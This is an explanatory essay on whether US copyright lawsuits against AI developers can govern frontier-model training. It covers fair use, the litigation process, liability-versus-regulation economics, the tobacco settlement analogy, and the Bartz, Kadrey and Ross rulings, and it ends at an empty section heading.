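# Can copyright lawsuits govern the training of frontier AI models?

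## How training a model involves copyright

Authors, publishers, musicians, film studios and other owners of creative work have sued AI companies, accusing them of copying that work without permission to build their products. Most of the suits are in the United States. The defendants include developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Only a handful of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The models learn from training data, which includes text, images, audio, video and code. Developers took much of this material from the open web and some of it from shadow libraries, websites such as LibGen that distribute books or papers without the rights holders' permission. Whether developers needed permission was still an open question in US law in late 2026. The answer could affect who can afford to build a frontier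 model and what goes into it, which a regulator might otherwise decide.

### One book, from file to output

US law gives the copyright owner of a novel the exclusive rights to reproduce it, prepare derivative works such as translations and sequels, distribute copies to the public, and perform or display it publicly. Anyone else who does one of these things without permission infringes, unless a defence applies. Copyright does not protect ideas, facts or style, so a person who reads the novel and learns from it does not infringe. Training involves copyright because a computer must copy the novel before it can process it.

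A developer first acquires the text by licensing a file from the publisher, buying and scanning a paper copy, scraping a web page, or downloading a file from a shadow library. Scanning and downloading each create a new copy, so they involve the reproduction right. Someone who buys a paper book may resell or destroy it, but the purchase does not by itself include a right to copy the text. Downloading through the file-sharing protocol BitTorrent can also involve the distribution right, because downloaders usually upload pieces of the file to strangers. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 separately forbids breaking a digital lock on a work, or removing its author's name and copyright notice in ways that help infringement. Plaintiffs claim violations of these rules often enough that the website Chat GPT Is Eating the World, which tracks the suits, gives each rule its own column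 in its *Updated Master Chart of Copyright, DMCA and Other Claims* (2026).

Storing training data creates more copies. A developer may keep the raw download, a cleaned text without page numbers, a filtered collection that includes the cleaned text, and backups of all of these, and each one is a reproduction. It may also keep the novel in a general library for purposes it has not yet chosen, and a court may assess that library separately from the training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by book authors, the judge reached different conclusions about the library of pirated books and the training (Contreras 2026).

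For training, software splits the novel into tokens, which are short strings of characters that each have a number. Processors load a stretch of tokens into memory, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, so that the token that actually comes next in the novel becomes slightly more probable. The algorithm is designed to lower the average of −log *p* over all the training data, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The text in memory is itself a copy under the Copyright Act if it lasts for "more than transitory duration".

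It is less clear whether the finished weights contain the novel. Nobody can read the text directly from the weights, but a model can memorise passages, especially ones that appear many times in its training data, and the right prompt can make it reproduce them nearly word for word. Copyright owners argue that a model with this capacity is itself a copy of the book, so each duplicate of the model would be another copy. Developers answer that the weights hold statistical patterns of language.

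The last stage is output. Output that closely follows the novel's sentences is another reproduction, and a new adventure for the novel's characters may be an unauthorised derivative work. A story that shares the novel's mood but none of its protected expression does not infringe. If the user caused the copying, the owner may have to rely on secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for helping or encouraging others to infringe, to hold the developer liable. A developer can reduce its legal risk at this stage by blocking outputs that repeat protected text, but this does not undo the copies already made during acquisition, storage and training.

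### The fair use defence

For those earlier copies, developers rely mainly on fair use, the US defence that permits some copying without permission. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors, and a judge weighs them together, case by case:

1. The purpose and character of the use: a critic who quotes a paragraph of the novel in order to review it has a better claim than a magazine that reprints the paragraph to entertain its readers.
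2. The nature of the copied work: copying from a repair manual is easier to defend than copying from a poem, because copyright protects creative expression more strongly than factual writing.
3. The amount copied: ten lines are easier to defend than a chapter, though even a short extract can weigh heavily if it gives away the heart of the book.
4. The effect on the market for the work: a free scan that students download in place of buying the textbook counts against the copier, while a parody that merely puts readers off the original does not.

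Much of the argument under the first factor concerns whether a use is transformative, meaning that its purpose or character differs from the original's. In 2023 the Supreme Court tightened the test for transformative use in a case about a portrait of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol based on a photograph. Courts have since looked for a clear reason for the copying itself, according to *Copyright's Big Year* (2026), the law firm Debevoise's review of the previous year's rulings.

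The fair use factors point in different directions for training. Developers copy whole books, many of them highly creative, which weighs against them on the second and third factors. They hope to win the first factor because their purpose in copying is quite unlike reading. In the largest pending case, Hendrix reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft say that their models "learn" from the works and do not reproduce them, while the publishers say that unlicensed copying has yielded products that compete with their own. The two sides therefore dispute which harms count under the fourth factor. A chatbot that recites a novel plainly competes with it. Owners also cite lost licence fees and market dilution, the theory that a model harms authors by flooding their market with competing works even where no output copies theirs. Trial judges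 have disagreed on these points.

### Who can sue, and how a case proceeds

Only the owner of an exclusive right can sue for its infringement. For a novel, that may be the author, the publisher or both, depending on their contract. Copyright arises as soon as the author writes the words down, but the owner of a US work must register it with the Copyright Office before suing. An owner who registered before the infringement began, or within three months of publication, can claim statutory damages, which are set per infringed work and require no proof of loss.

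Large publishers and record labels routinely register their work. Bloggers and forum users mostly do not, although their writing is also in the training data, so the registration requirement favours organised owners. Some plaintiffs have avoided the requirement by bringing DMCA claims, which most courts allow without registration. Programmers who sued GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, took one such claim, about missing copyright notices, to the federal appeals court for the western states.

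A suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff states what it owns and alleges how the defendant infringed it. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss the case, and the judge dismisses any claim that would fail even if every alleged fact were true. In the next stage, discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents and data. Developers seldom publish lists of what they trained on, so discovery may be the first chance for copyright owners to examine the training data. The demands can be very large. Law360 reported in November 2025 that a magistrate judge had ordered OpenAI to give news outlets 20 million anonymised user logs.

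When a few authors want to sue on behalf of thousands, they ask the judge for class certification. The judge must find that the members' claims raise enough of the same questions and that the named authors can fairly represent the rest. In this kind of damages case, members can opt out and sue on their own. The publisher of the "Chicken Soup for the Soul" books opted out of the *Bartz* settlement with Anthropic and sued much of the AI industry in March 2026, Bloomberg Law reported in *'Chicken Soup' Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026).

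Either side can then seek summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, by arguing that the important facts are not in dispute. The three US fair use rulings that Contreras listed in July 2026 all came at this step. An appeal normally has to wait until the trial court has finished with the case, unless the courts agree to an early one. They agreed in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, over an AI tool for legal research, and the appeals court in Philadelphia heard argument on 11 June 2026. They allowed no early appeal on fair use in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another authors' suit, where other issues still had to go to trial. Appeals matter to anyone who wants a general rule, because an appeals court's decision binds every federal trial court in its region, while a trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, even in the same courthouse.

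The suits against OpenAI show another way to get a single answer. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, sued the company in New York in September 2023, the *New York Times* followed in December, and other owners sued in California. Federal law lets a panel of judges send cases from different districts to one judge when they share questions of fact. These suits shared questions about what OpenAI had copied, from where, and how it had trained its models. With one judge, the company's engineers need not testify about the same datasets in a dozen cases, and the parties avoid conflicting orders about the same documents. The panel issued its order on 3 April 2025, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026). The order sent a dozen suits to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, and others have been added since. He handles only the work before trial, after which any unresolved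 case from another district returns there.

In September 2026, two years and nine months after the *Times* sued, parties to the joined cases asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial. On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Hendrix lists film and music unions, library associations, venture capitalists, rival AI companies and the economist Joseph Stiglitz among those behind them. Few of these outsiders have any stake in what OpenAI owes the plaintiffs, so they evidently expect the ruling to affect many others besides the parties. As of 11 November Stein had not ruled.

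### The size of the docket

The number of US copyright suits against AI companies tripled in fourteen months. The site Chat GPT Is Eating the World counted 46 on 30 June 2025 in its *Master List of Lawsuits v. AI* (2024), which it keeps up to date, and 65 on 5 December in its *Map of AI Copyright Lawsuits*. In February 2026 the site expected the count to pass 100 by the end of the year. The count reached 100 on 3 April in its map *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026). It was 128 on 19 July in the site's *Latest US Map of Copyright Suits v. AI Companies* (2026), and 139 in the map of 31 August.

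From December to August, that is a little over eight new suits a month. The pace seems to have held, since Harfield (2026) counted eight more for November in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, written for the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents rights holders. If September and October were similar, the total had passed 160 by the start of December. In late February 2026, the site listed 85 suits in the United States and 27 outside it.

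These totals overstate the number of separate disputes about training. The maps still include cases that plaintiffs have settled or dropped, as well as suits against the shadow libraries and one by a pension plan against the software company Adobe. Some plaintiffs also file nearly the same case repeatedly. On the map of 29 August, the video producer Ted Entertainment has seven suits against seven companies, and a plaintiff named Beaulier has four. However, the site leaves out scraping cases that make no copyright claim, such as the discussion site Reddit's suit against Anthropic.

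Book authors and publishers bring many of the suits. *The U.S. copyright lawsuits against AI companies continue unabated* (2025) calls their approach of suing one developer after another for downloading pirated books, following the example of *Bartz*, the "Shadow Library Strategy". News organisations also bring many suits. CNN sued the AI search company Perplexity in May 2026 after licensing talks failed, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from May 2026* (2026). A coalition of publishers sued OpenAI and Microsoft the next month, as Bryant reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft Sued for Mass Copyright Infringement by News Publisher Coalition* (2026). Music publishers filed most of August's new cases, Kim noted in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026* (2026). Other plaintiffs include Disney, the photo agency Getty Images, visual artists, programmers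 and Encyclopaedia Britannica.

The defendants are just as mixed. Many do not build frontier models, including the music generators Suno and Uncharted Labs, the image generator Midjourney, and companies such as Salesforce, Snap and Roblox, whose main business isn't AI. Copyright owners have also sued the Chinese developers MiniMax and ByteDance, and nearly every large American developer. In October 2025 the site's *Updated Map of US copyright suits v. AI* (2025) compared the docket to mass toxic tort litigation and found only two notable US companies that nobody had sued, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI. Ted Entertainment has since sued Amazon, and the "Chicken Soup" complaint named xAI. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports three more suits against xAI, brought by two publishers and a group of authors over the use of books to train its Grok model.

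## What it would mean for lawsuits to govern an industry

Lawsuits govern an industry when, like a regulator, they set rules that the whole industry follows in advance, including companies that nobody has sued. Frequent litigation alone is not enough, because a developer can face many copyright suits and still train its models as it likes.

Most lawsuits don't govern an industry. When a court orders a developer to pay a novelist for copying one book, that compensates the novelist, but other developers may learn little about what they can copy. AI companies can pay publishers a billion dollars in a large settlement and go on training as before. Private licences bind only the companies that sign them. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) reports that AI companies and rights holders had signed about 280 content licences by April 2026. Payments and licences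 help govern the industry only if the legal threat behind them changes how developers in general behave.

The idea of regulating an industry through lawsuits is older than the AI suits. At a Manhattan Institute conference, James Wootton of the US Chamber of Commerce recalled former US Labor Secretary Robert Reich's remark that the era of big government was over and the era of regulation through litigation had begun. Wootton added that Reich had since voiced doubts. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, describes how regulators and private lawyers sue the major firms in an industry, such as tobacco or diesel engines, and obtain limits on their future conduct. If a few firms make most of the product, suing them covers almost as much of the industry as an agency's rule would. Frontier AI has few developers, so it looks like a good candidate for this approach.

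### Five tests

Suppose that the rule is "do not train on pirated books". For lawsuits to govern training through such a rule, they would have to pass five tests:

1. **Developers can know the rule in advance.** A company that is assembling a dataset now needs to know whether a pirated book may go into it. A ruling three years later cannot guide that choice.
2. **Breaking the rule costs enough to change conduct.** Let *c* be the cost of obeying, *D* the payment for disobeying and *q* the probability of having to make that payment. A developer that cares only about money obeys when *c* is less than *qD*. If buying the books costs $50 million and piracy carries a 2 per cent chance of a $1.5 billion payment, the expected payment is $30 million and piracy is cheaper. At a 10 per cent chance it is $150 million, and the developer buys the books.
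3. **The rule reaches every frontier developer.** That includes developers abroad, developers that have already settled and developers that do not exist yet.
4. **The process brings out the information that enforcement needs.** Somebody outside the company has to be able to find out which books it copied, and from where.
5. **The rule's aims match the public's.** A clear, costly and universal rule can still serve a narrow group, or leave the most serious risks alone.

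Agencies would not pass all five perfectly either. Their rules can be vague, their fines small and their inspectors few. A fair assessment therefore compares lawsuits with regulation as it actually works.

### Shavell's comparison of liability with regulation

The standard framework for comparing liability with regulation comes from *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Under liability, a party pays after it has caused harm, while under regulation an authority sets standards and checks compliance whether or not harm has occurred.

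*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out the simple model on which the case for liability rests. A party spends *x* on precautions, and the probability *p*(*x*) of a harm *h* falls as *x* rises. The best level of precaution for society minimizes the total expected cost, *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. If the party must pay *h* whenever the harm happens, it faces this same expected cost, so it chooses the best level without an official telling it what to do. The 1984 article identifies four factors that determine how well this works compared with regulation: who knows more about the activity, whether the injurer can pay, whether it can escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

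Liability has an advantage over regulation when regulators know little about an activity, because they will set the wrong standard. This applies in part to model training. Developers know what a source of text adds to a model and what it costs to filter, copyright owners know what they would charge for a licence, and no agency knows the value of millions of separate works. But liability also relies on victims to notice the harm, and a novelist cannot see a copy of their book inside a data centre. Shavell thinks regulation may do better where detecting the harm takes the state's effort. Copyright owners depend on leaks, telltale outputs or discovery to learn what a developer used. A legal duty to disclose training data would give them this information more directly than a series of suits.

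Economists call an injurer judgment-proof if its assets fall short of the harm it might cause. A firm whose assets *y* are smaller than the harm *h* weighs the cost of precautions against an expected loss of *p*(*x*)*y* instead of *p*(*x*)*h*, so it takes too little care. A small AI company could be judgment-proof. In *Bartz*, the class covered 482,460 works, and statutory damages could have run from about $360 million to about $72 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Copyright Law Set to Govern AI Under Trump's Executive Order* (2026). Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 a work.

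A developer that can pay often faces the opposite danger, that damages exceed the harm. When liability does not depend on carelessness, damages should equal the harm, *h*, unless injurers sometimes escape liability. Shavell shows that if they pay only with probability *q*, the right award is *h*/*q*. If copying a book costs its author $3,000 and copiers pay one time in ten, the right award is $30,000. The statutory maximum of $150,000 would be right only if copiers paid one time in fifty. Fair use complicates this, because a developer whose copying is fair pays nothing, much as a careful driver pays nothing under the law of negligence. When it is unclear which copying is fair, high damages can make a developer too cautious, and it may leave out works that it could lawfully have used.

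A developer can escape suit for harm worth preventing, because people sue when they expect to recover more than the suit costs them and have no reason to count the deterrence it would create. A blogger with a $50 loss will not sue, even if a cheap precaution would have prevented the same loss to a million other bloggers. Class actions and statutory damages reduce the problem, though mainly for owners who registered their works. The same incentive can also produce too many suits. Even if every developer stopped using shadow libraries, copyright owners could still profit from suing over old downloads, and those suits would do little to change future conduct.

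**What each system costs.** Liability can be cheaper than regulation, even though several estimates that Shavell cites put the cost of lawyers, litigants' time and other expenses at a dollar or more for each dollar that victims receive. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, gives the example of a $2,000 sprinkler system that cuts a restaurant's risk of a $100,000 fire from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. The threat of paying for a fire is enough to make the owner install it. If checking for sprinklers costs $500, a regulator who inspects every restaurant spends that much on each, while a court checks only the 1 per cent that burn, at an average cost of $5 per restaurant.

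Most of that saving disappears with model training. Fires are rare, but every frontier developer copies protected works, so owners have grounds to sue all of them. Courts then hear much the same question repeatedly, in cases that cost far more than an inspection, whereas a regulator could answer the question once.

Shavell's working paper *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) concludes that liability is appropriate for ordinary private injuries, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) finds that using both is generally best, because regulators lack knowledge and injurers sometimes escape paying. By this reasoning, lawsuits are better for pricing the works used in training, and regulation is better for detecting copying and setting one rule for everybody.

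### The tobacco settlement of 1998

The best-known American attempt to govern an industry by lawsuit ended in the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998. Smokers had sued cigarette companies for decades and lost. In the mid-1990s state attorneys general tried a new claim. They argued that the companies' misconduct had caused smoking-related illness, which the states paid to treat through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes.

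*Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* (Viscusi and Hersch, 2010) describes how the tobacco companies first sought a national deal in Congress that would protect them from class actions and punitive damages. They withdrew when later drafts removed the protection and raised the payments. Four states then settled separately for $36.8 billion, and the other 46 signed the joint agreement, although no state's case had reached a verdict.

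The companies agreed to pay the 46 states about $206 billion over the first 25 years, and to keep paying after that. Unlike ordinary damages, which depend on past harm, these payments rise and fall with current cigarette sales. They therefore work like a tax, which came to about 40 cents a pack counting the four earlier deals, or 18.4 per cent of the average price before the agreement. Earlier research had found that a 10 per cent price rise cuts cigarette sales by 4 to 7 per cent, which implies that sales would fall by 7 to 13 per cent. The economists Sloan and Trogdon separately estimated that the agreement cut smoking rates by 13 per cent among people aged 18 to 20 and by 5 per cent among older people. The payments did change conduct, though largely by making smokers pay more.

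The agreement also restricted marketing, which the states' legal claims had not covered. It banned advertising aimed at young people, cartoon characters, outdoor advertisements, branded merchandise and paid appearances in films. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, lists narrower limits, such as one brand-name sponsorship a year for each manufacturer. Viscusi and Hersch report that spending on outdoor advertising fell from $353 million in 1998 to under $10 million in 2005. Over the same years, spending on price discounts and promotional allowances tripled, from $3.4 billion to $10.6 billion. The companies obeyed the specific bans and spent more on a form of marketing that the agreement still allowed.

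A contract cannot bind a company that has not signed it, so a cigarette maker outside the deal could have avoided the payments and undercut the companies that made them. To prevent this, the negotiators required states that wanted a share of the money to pass "Qualifying Statutes", which made outside companies set aside a matching amount for every pack they sold. The Alaska Legislature's analysis of its own bill describes these funds as a reserve for future claims against those companies. A company could get its money back after 25 years if it had done nothing wrong, but even a company founded after 1998, which could not have caused any of the earlier illness, had to pay in. More than 45 companies eventually joined the agreement, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *The Master Settlement Agreement*.

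The lawsuits therefore reached the whole industry only with the help of dozens of statutes. No such statutes support the copyright suits against AI developers. Anthropic's settlement binds only Anthropic and the members of the class, and no law requires a rival developer to set aside $3,100 for each book it copies.

#### The charge that such deals bypass legislatures

The economist W. Kip Viscusi (2002), in *Regulation through Litigation*, objects that financial pressure from lawsuits forces companies to accept negotiated policies, with less public input and accountability than government regulation. In the tobacco case, a small group of attorneys general played the main part in secret negotiations. No state legislature ratified the agreement, and no agency published a draft for comment or weighed its costs and benefits. William Pryor, then Alabama's deputy attorney general, had argued that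 if the state wanted to raise taxes on tobacco, its legislature should do so.

Legislatures did vote on the escrow laws, but only after others had settled the terms, and refusing would have cost their states money. Viscusi and Hersch report that from 2000 to 2005 the states spent only 3.5 per cent of the settlement money on tobacco control and 23 per cent on filling holes in their budgets. The states also acquired a stake in the companies' survival. In 2003 a $10.2 billion verdict in Illinois threatened the solvency of Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, and bonds backed by the settlement payments lost 20 per cent of their value. Authors and publishers who come to rely on licence fees from an AI developer could likewise acquire a stake in its survival.

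There is only weak evidence that the levy on new entrants and the limits on advertising protected the established companies, as critics also feared they would. The standard index of market concentration, which reaches 10,000 for a monopoly, was 3,327 in 1998 and 3,336 in 2005.

Patrick Luff (2015), in *Regulating Tobacco Through Litigation*, replies that critics should compare the lawsuits with what other institutions would have done instead. Congress had exempted tobacco from several health statutes, so the realistic alternative in the 1990s was weak regulation. Luff argues that courts produced better technical information about tobacco and could avoid the barriers that held other institutions back. Minnesota's settlement put documents from discovery online, where later plaintiffs could use them at little cost, and the Truth Initiative's *Master Settlement Agreement* says the public gained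 access to "many millions" of the companies' internal documents.

The attorneys general also point to results. US cigarette consumption fell by more than half between 1998 and 2019, and regular smoking among high-school students fell from 36.4 per cent in 1997 to 6 per cent in 2019. The agreement cannot explain the whole decline, since 45 states raised their own cigarette taxes in the decade after it, and Sloan and Trogdon estimate that its effect was much smaller. Luff's reply is more convincing as a defence of lawsuits that prepare the way for legislation. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco, which no settlement with the states could have given it. Viscusi and Hersch see that law as the culmination of an effort that began with the attempt to settle the suits.

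### Copyright in place of an AI statute

Some lawyers think copyright is already filling a similar gap for AI. In January 2026, Michael McLaughlin of the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney predicted in Bloomberg Government that it would become the "dominant regulator of AI". The federal government had just moved to override state AI laws, and Congress had not replaced them with a general AI statute. Copyright law was untouched, and it already had the tools of a strict regulator: liability without proof of carelessness, statutory damages and class actions. A developer that fears such lawsuits will buy or license its data and record each work's source. If developers do this before anybody sues them, copyright is governing in the full sense.

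This is plausible for the sources of training data, though McLaughlin treats some points as settled that rest on a few trial rulings. It is much less plausible for AI as a whole. Copyright protects authors' control over their works and the markets for them. It has no rules about which dangerous capabilities a model may have, how developers must evaluate models, or when they may deploy them.

A developer could license every text it uses, including thousands of virology papers, and still produce a model that can help a user make a biological weapon. Copyright law would give nobody a claim against that developer for its training. Another developer that pirated ten thousand romance novels to build a harmless story generator could face ruinous damages. Copyright law could hardly do otherwise, because the danger in a virology paper lies in its facts and methods, which copyright does not protect.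 Models also gain abilities through reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and an algorithm strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. A developer can write those tasks itself, without copying anybody's book.

The court's powers have the same limits. A judge who finds infringement can award damages, forbid further copying and order the destruction of infringing copies. The judge has no grounds to order a test of how well the model answers questions about pathogens, since no plaintiff's copyright depends on the result. In discovery, the plaintiffs' experts search the training data for books and articles and the outputs for copied passages, but they have no reason to check whether the model deceives its users.

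Copyright suits could still help with safety indirectly. An inspector checking whether a model had trained on pathogen data would need much the same inventory of training data that a publisher wants, so records kept for copyright purposes could also be used for safety inspections. Suits might also make training slower or more expensive, but they would do this to safe models as readily as to dangerous ones.

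Even a liability law written for AI accidents would have trouble deterring the worst ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the judgment-proof problem to frontier AI. A developer can lose only its assets, however large the disaster, so the threat of damages cannot make it take the full harm into account. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer that prices the risk correctly would charge the developer for expected losses each year. Shavell's reasoning also implies that hazards of this size call for direct regulation.

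The tobacco suits had an advantage that the copyright suits lack. The attorneys general were public officials, and the agreement they signed was meant to reduce smoking, the source of the harm. Most copyright owners who sue AI companies want payment or control over their work, and they can win both even if the developer's model remains dangerous.

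## What US courts have decided about training

Developers have three main US rulings to guide them on what they may copy for training. Trial judges in San Francisco decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* two days apart in June 2025. Both cases concerned large language models, and both developers won on training, though for reasons that partly conflict. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, decided *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. It held that a start-up had no fair use defence for training a legal search tool on a competitor's editorial notes. Only the Third Circuit's ruling binds other judges, and only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, so it does not bind the New York court hearing the joined suits against OpenAI.

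### *Bartz*: lawful training, unlawful library

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction writers sued Anthropic over the books used to train its Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, most of them from LibGen and a similar site called the Pirate Library Mirror. It later spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand, then cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept files from both sources in one permanent library and picked books from it for training. Judge William Alsup treated the training, the scanning and the pirated library as separate uses and applied the fair use factors to each.

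Alsup found the purpose of the training "exceedingly transformative". He compared a model that learns from novels to write something else to a person who reads to become a writer. The creative nature of the books counted against Anthropic under the second fair use factor. Copying whole books did not count against it under the third, because training needs a great deal of text and the company showed none of the copied text to the public. The plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing passage, and Anthropic had put filters between the model and its users to prevent that. Alsup noted that infringing outputs would have made it a different case.

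Under the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market, the authors predicted that many AI-written books would compete with theirs. Alsup answered that teaching children to write also creates competitors, and that copyright does not protect authors from this kind of competition. The authors also argued that they had lost the fees Anthropic would have paid to license their books for training. Alsup rejected that too, because in his view the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to a market for such licences.

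Scanning the purchased books was fair use for a much narrower reason. Each digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought and then destroyed, so the number of copies did not grow, and no one outside the company received the files.

Alsup ruled that the pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic argued that it had taken the books to train on them, but it kept the files for whatever use might come up, even after deciding not to train on some of them again. Each download replaced a copy it could have bought. Alsup also doubted that any developer could justify pirating a book that was on sale, even if it trained on the file at once and then deleted it. He did not have to decide that question, because Anthropic had kept all the files. The company later settled with the authors, so no appeals court has reviewed the ruling.

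A developer can follow *Bartz* fairly easily and cheaply by buying a copy of a book, scanning it, training on it and filtering the model's outputs. A second-hand paperback costs a few dollars, none of which goes to the author.

### *Kadrey*: a win for Meta and a warning to everybody else

Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Richard Kadrey, sued Meta, which had looked into licensing books for its Llama models and then downloaded them from shadow libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed with Alsup that the training was highly transformative, because people read novels for pleasure or instruction but use Llama to draft emails, translate or write code. He also agreed that the second fair use factor favoured the authors and that copying whole books was reasonable for the purpose.

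The two judges disagreed about the downloads. Chhabria judged Meta's downloading by its purpose, which was to train Llama, rather than as a separate use. He accepted that piracy could matter in another case, for example if a developer's downloads had helped to keep the pirate sites going, but the plaintiffs had offered no evidence that Meta's downloads did so. The ruling did not cover their claim that Meta had also distributed books while downloading them through BitTorrent.

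Chhabria considered the fourth factor the most important and examined three kinds of harm under it. The first was that Llama might reproduce the books, but Meta's expert could not get it to produce more than about 50 words from any of them, even with prompts designed for the purpose. The second was the loss of licence fees, an argument he rejected as circular. The third was market dilution, which he thought could well defeat fair use in many cases, however transformative the training. But the plaintiffs had barely raised this argument and had no evidence for it, while Meta had evidence that Llama had not reduced their sales, so Meta won.

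Chhabria stressed that he had found only that these authors made the wrong arguments and did not present the evidence to support the right one, not that Meta's training was lawful in general. The case was not a class action, so the many other authors whose books Meta copied could still sue.

His approach is much harder for developers to comply with than Alsup's. A company assembling a dataset today would have to predict whether its model will reduce sales of, for example, romance novels two years from now, and whether a future plaintiff will hire an economist who can prove it. Two developers could train on the same books in the same way and get opposite rulings because one faced better-prepared authors.

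### *Ross*: the first appellate ruling

*Ross* was a dispute over legal summaries, which are very different from novels. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a platform on which lawyers search for judicial opinions. Its editors write headnotes that summarise the points of law in each opinion, keeping each headnote to 800 characters where possible. Nobody owns the opinions themselves. The company Ross wanted to let lawyers ask legal questions in plain language and get back relevant passages from about ten million opinions.

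Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos for training its software to match legal questions with passages that answer them. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers turned Westlaw headnotes into the questions, and the passage labelled "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked to that headnote. The finished tool never displayed a headnote, and it was not generative AI because it wrote no text of its own.

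In *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc.* (Bibas, 2025), the trial judge revised his own 2023 opinion and ruled for Thomson Reuters without a trial. He considered 2,830 headnotes whose wording, according to Ross's own expert, closely matched the memo questions and differed from the underlying opinions. He concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 of them were copied.

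The Third Circuit agreed that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair. Writing for the court, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, goes through her treatment of each factor:

1. **Purpose.** Ross said that it used the headnotes only inside its training process. The court accepted that this was arguably a slight difference, then looked at what the training was for. Westlaw uses headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a tool that helps lawyers find relevant law. The use was therefore "minimally transformative, at best".
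2. **Nature of the work.** The headnotes were published and largely factual, which helped Ross slightly.
3. **Amount.** Ross had copied less than a tenth of one per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court replied that each headnote is a complete work, and that Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions instead.
4. **Market harm.** Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw in Westlaw's own market. It ran advertisements comparing the two, and some law firms switched.

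Ross compared itself to Google, which won a fair use case in 2015 after scanning millions of library books for a search engine. The court answered that Google's tool served a different purpose from the books and could lead people to buy them, whereas Ross wanted lawyers to leave Westlaw. Ross also relied on decisions that let programmers copy software when they had no other way to make programs work together, but it had no such need. Its contractors used headnotes because they were convenient, and "ease is not a justification for copying".

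Montgomery-Reeves gave as grounds that Ross aspired to be a direct competitor and that it used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. According to Brinsa, the finding of market harm also rested on Ross's competing product. Some press coverage described a much broader rule than the court stated. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reported that training is not fair use when a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging.

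The broader rule probably comes from the trial ruling, in which Bibas wrote that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough". In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Sag (2025) criticised Bibas for ranking market harm above every other factor, but thought his finding of harm might be reasonable in this case because Ross meant to compete with Westlaw. An appeals court can affirm a result without adopting every reason behind it, so the Third Circuit did not necessarily endorse that sentence.

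Two organisations with similar names read the decision in opposite ways. The Authors Alliance supports authors who want their work to circulate widely. In its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen argues that the court got the merger doctrine wrong and did a disservice to fair use. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect a sentence if there are only a few ways to express its idea. The doctrine could plausibly apply to a headnote, because an editor who must state a point of law briefly and accurately has few words to choose from. If the headnotes had no protection, Ross would not have needed a fair use defence.

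The Copyright Alliance thinks the decision reaches well beyond legal search, as Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect other litigants to test its reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

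The court's way of identifying a purpose could carry over to frontier models. It considered what the finished product was for, rather than what the software did with the headnotes during training. A chatbot that summarises the day's events serves a purpose quite like a newspaper's, while a coding assistant does not, even if both were trained on the same articles. A frontier model can do both jobs, and *Ross* gives no guidance on which one a judge should compare with the original. That comparison is easy for a narrow tool, so the ruling is a clearer warning to a start-up building a rival to one publisher than to the developer of a general-purpose model.

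The ruling may also change. In early October, Ross announced plans to seek Supreme Court review, according to *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026) from PayAuthors, a site that tracks these cases. Ross has since asked all the Third Circuit's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the panel "asked the wrong question" at every step, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

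### The argument from market dilution

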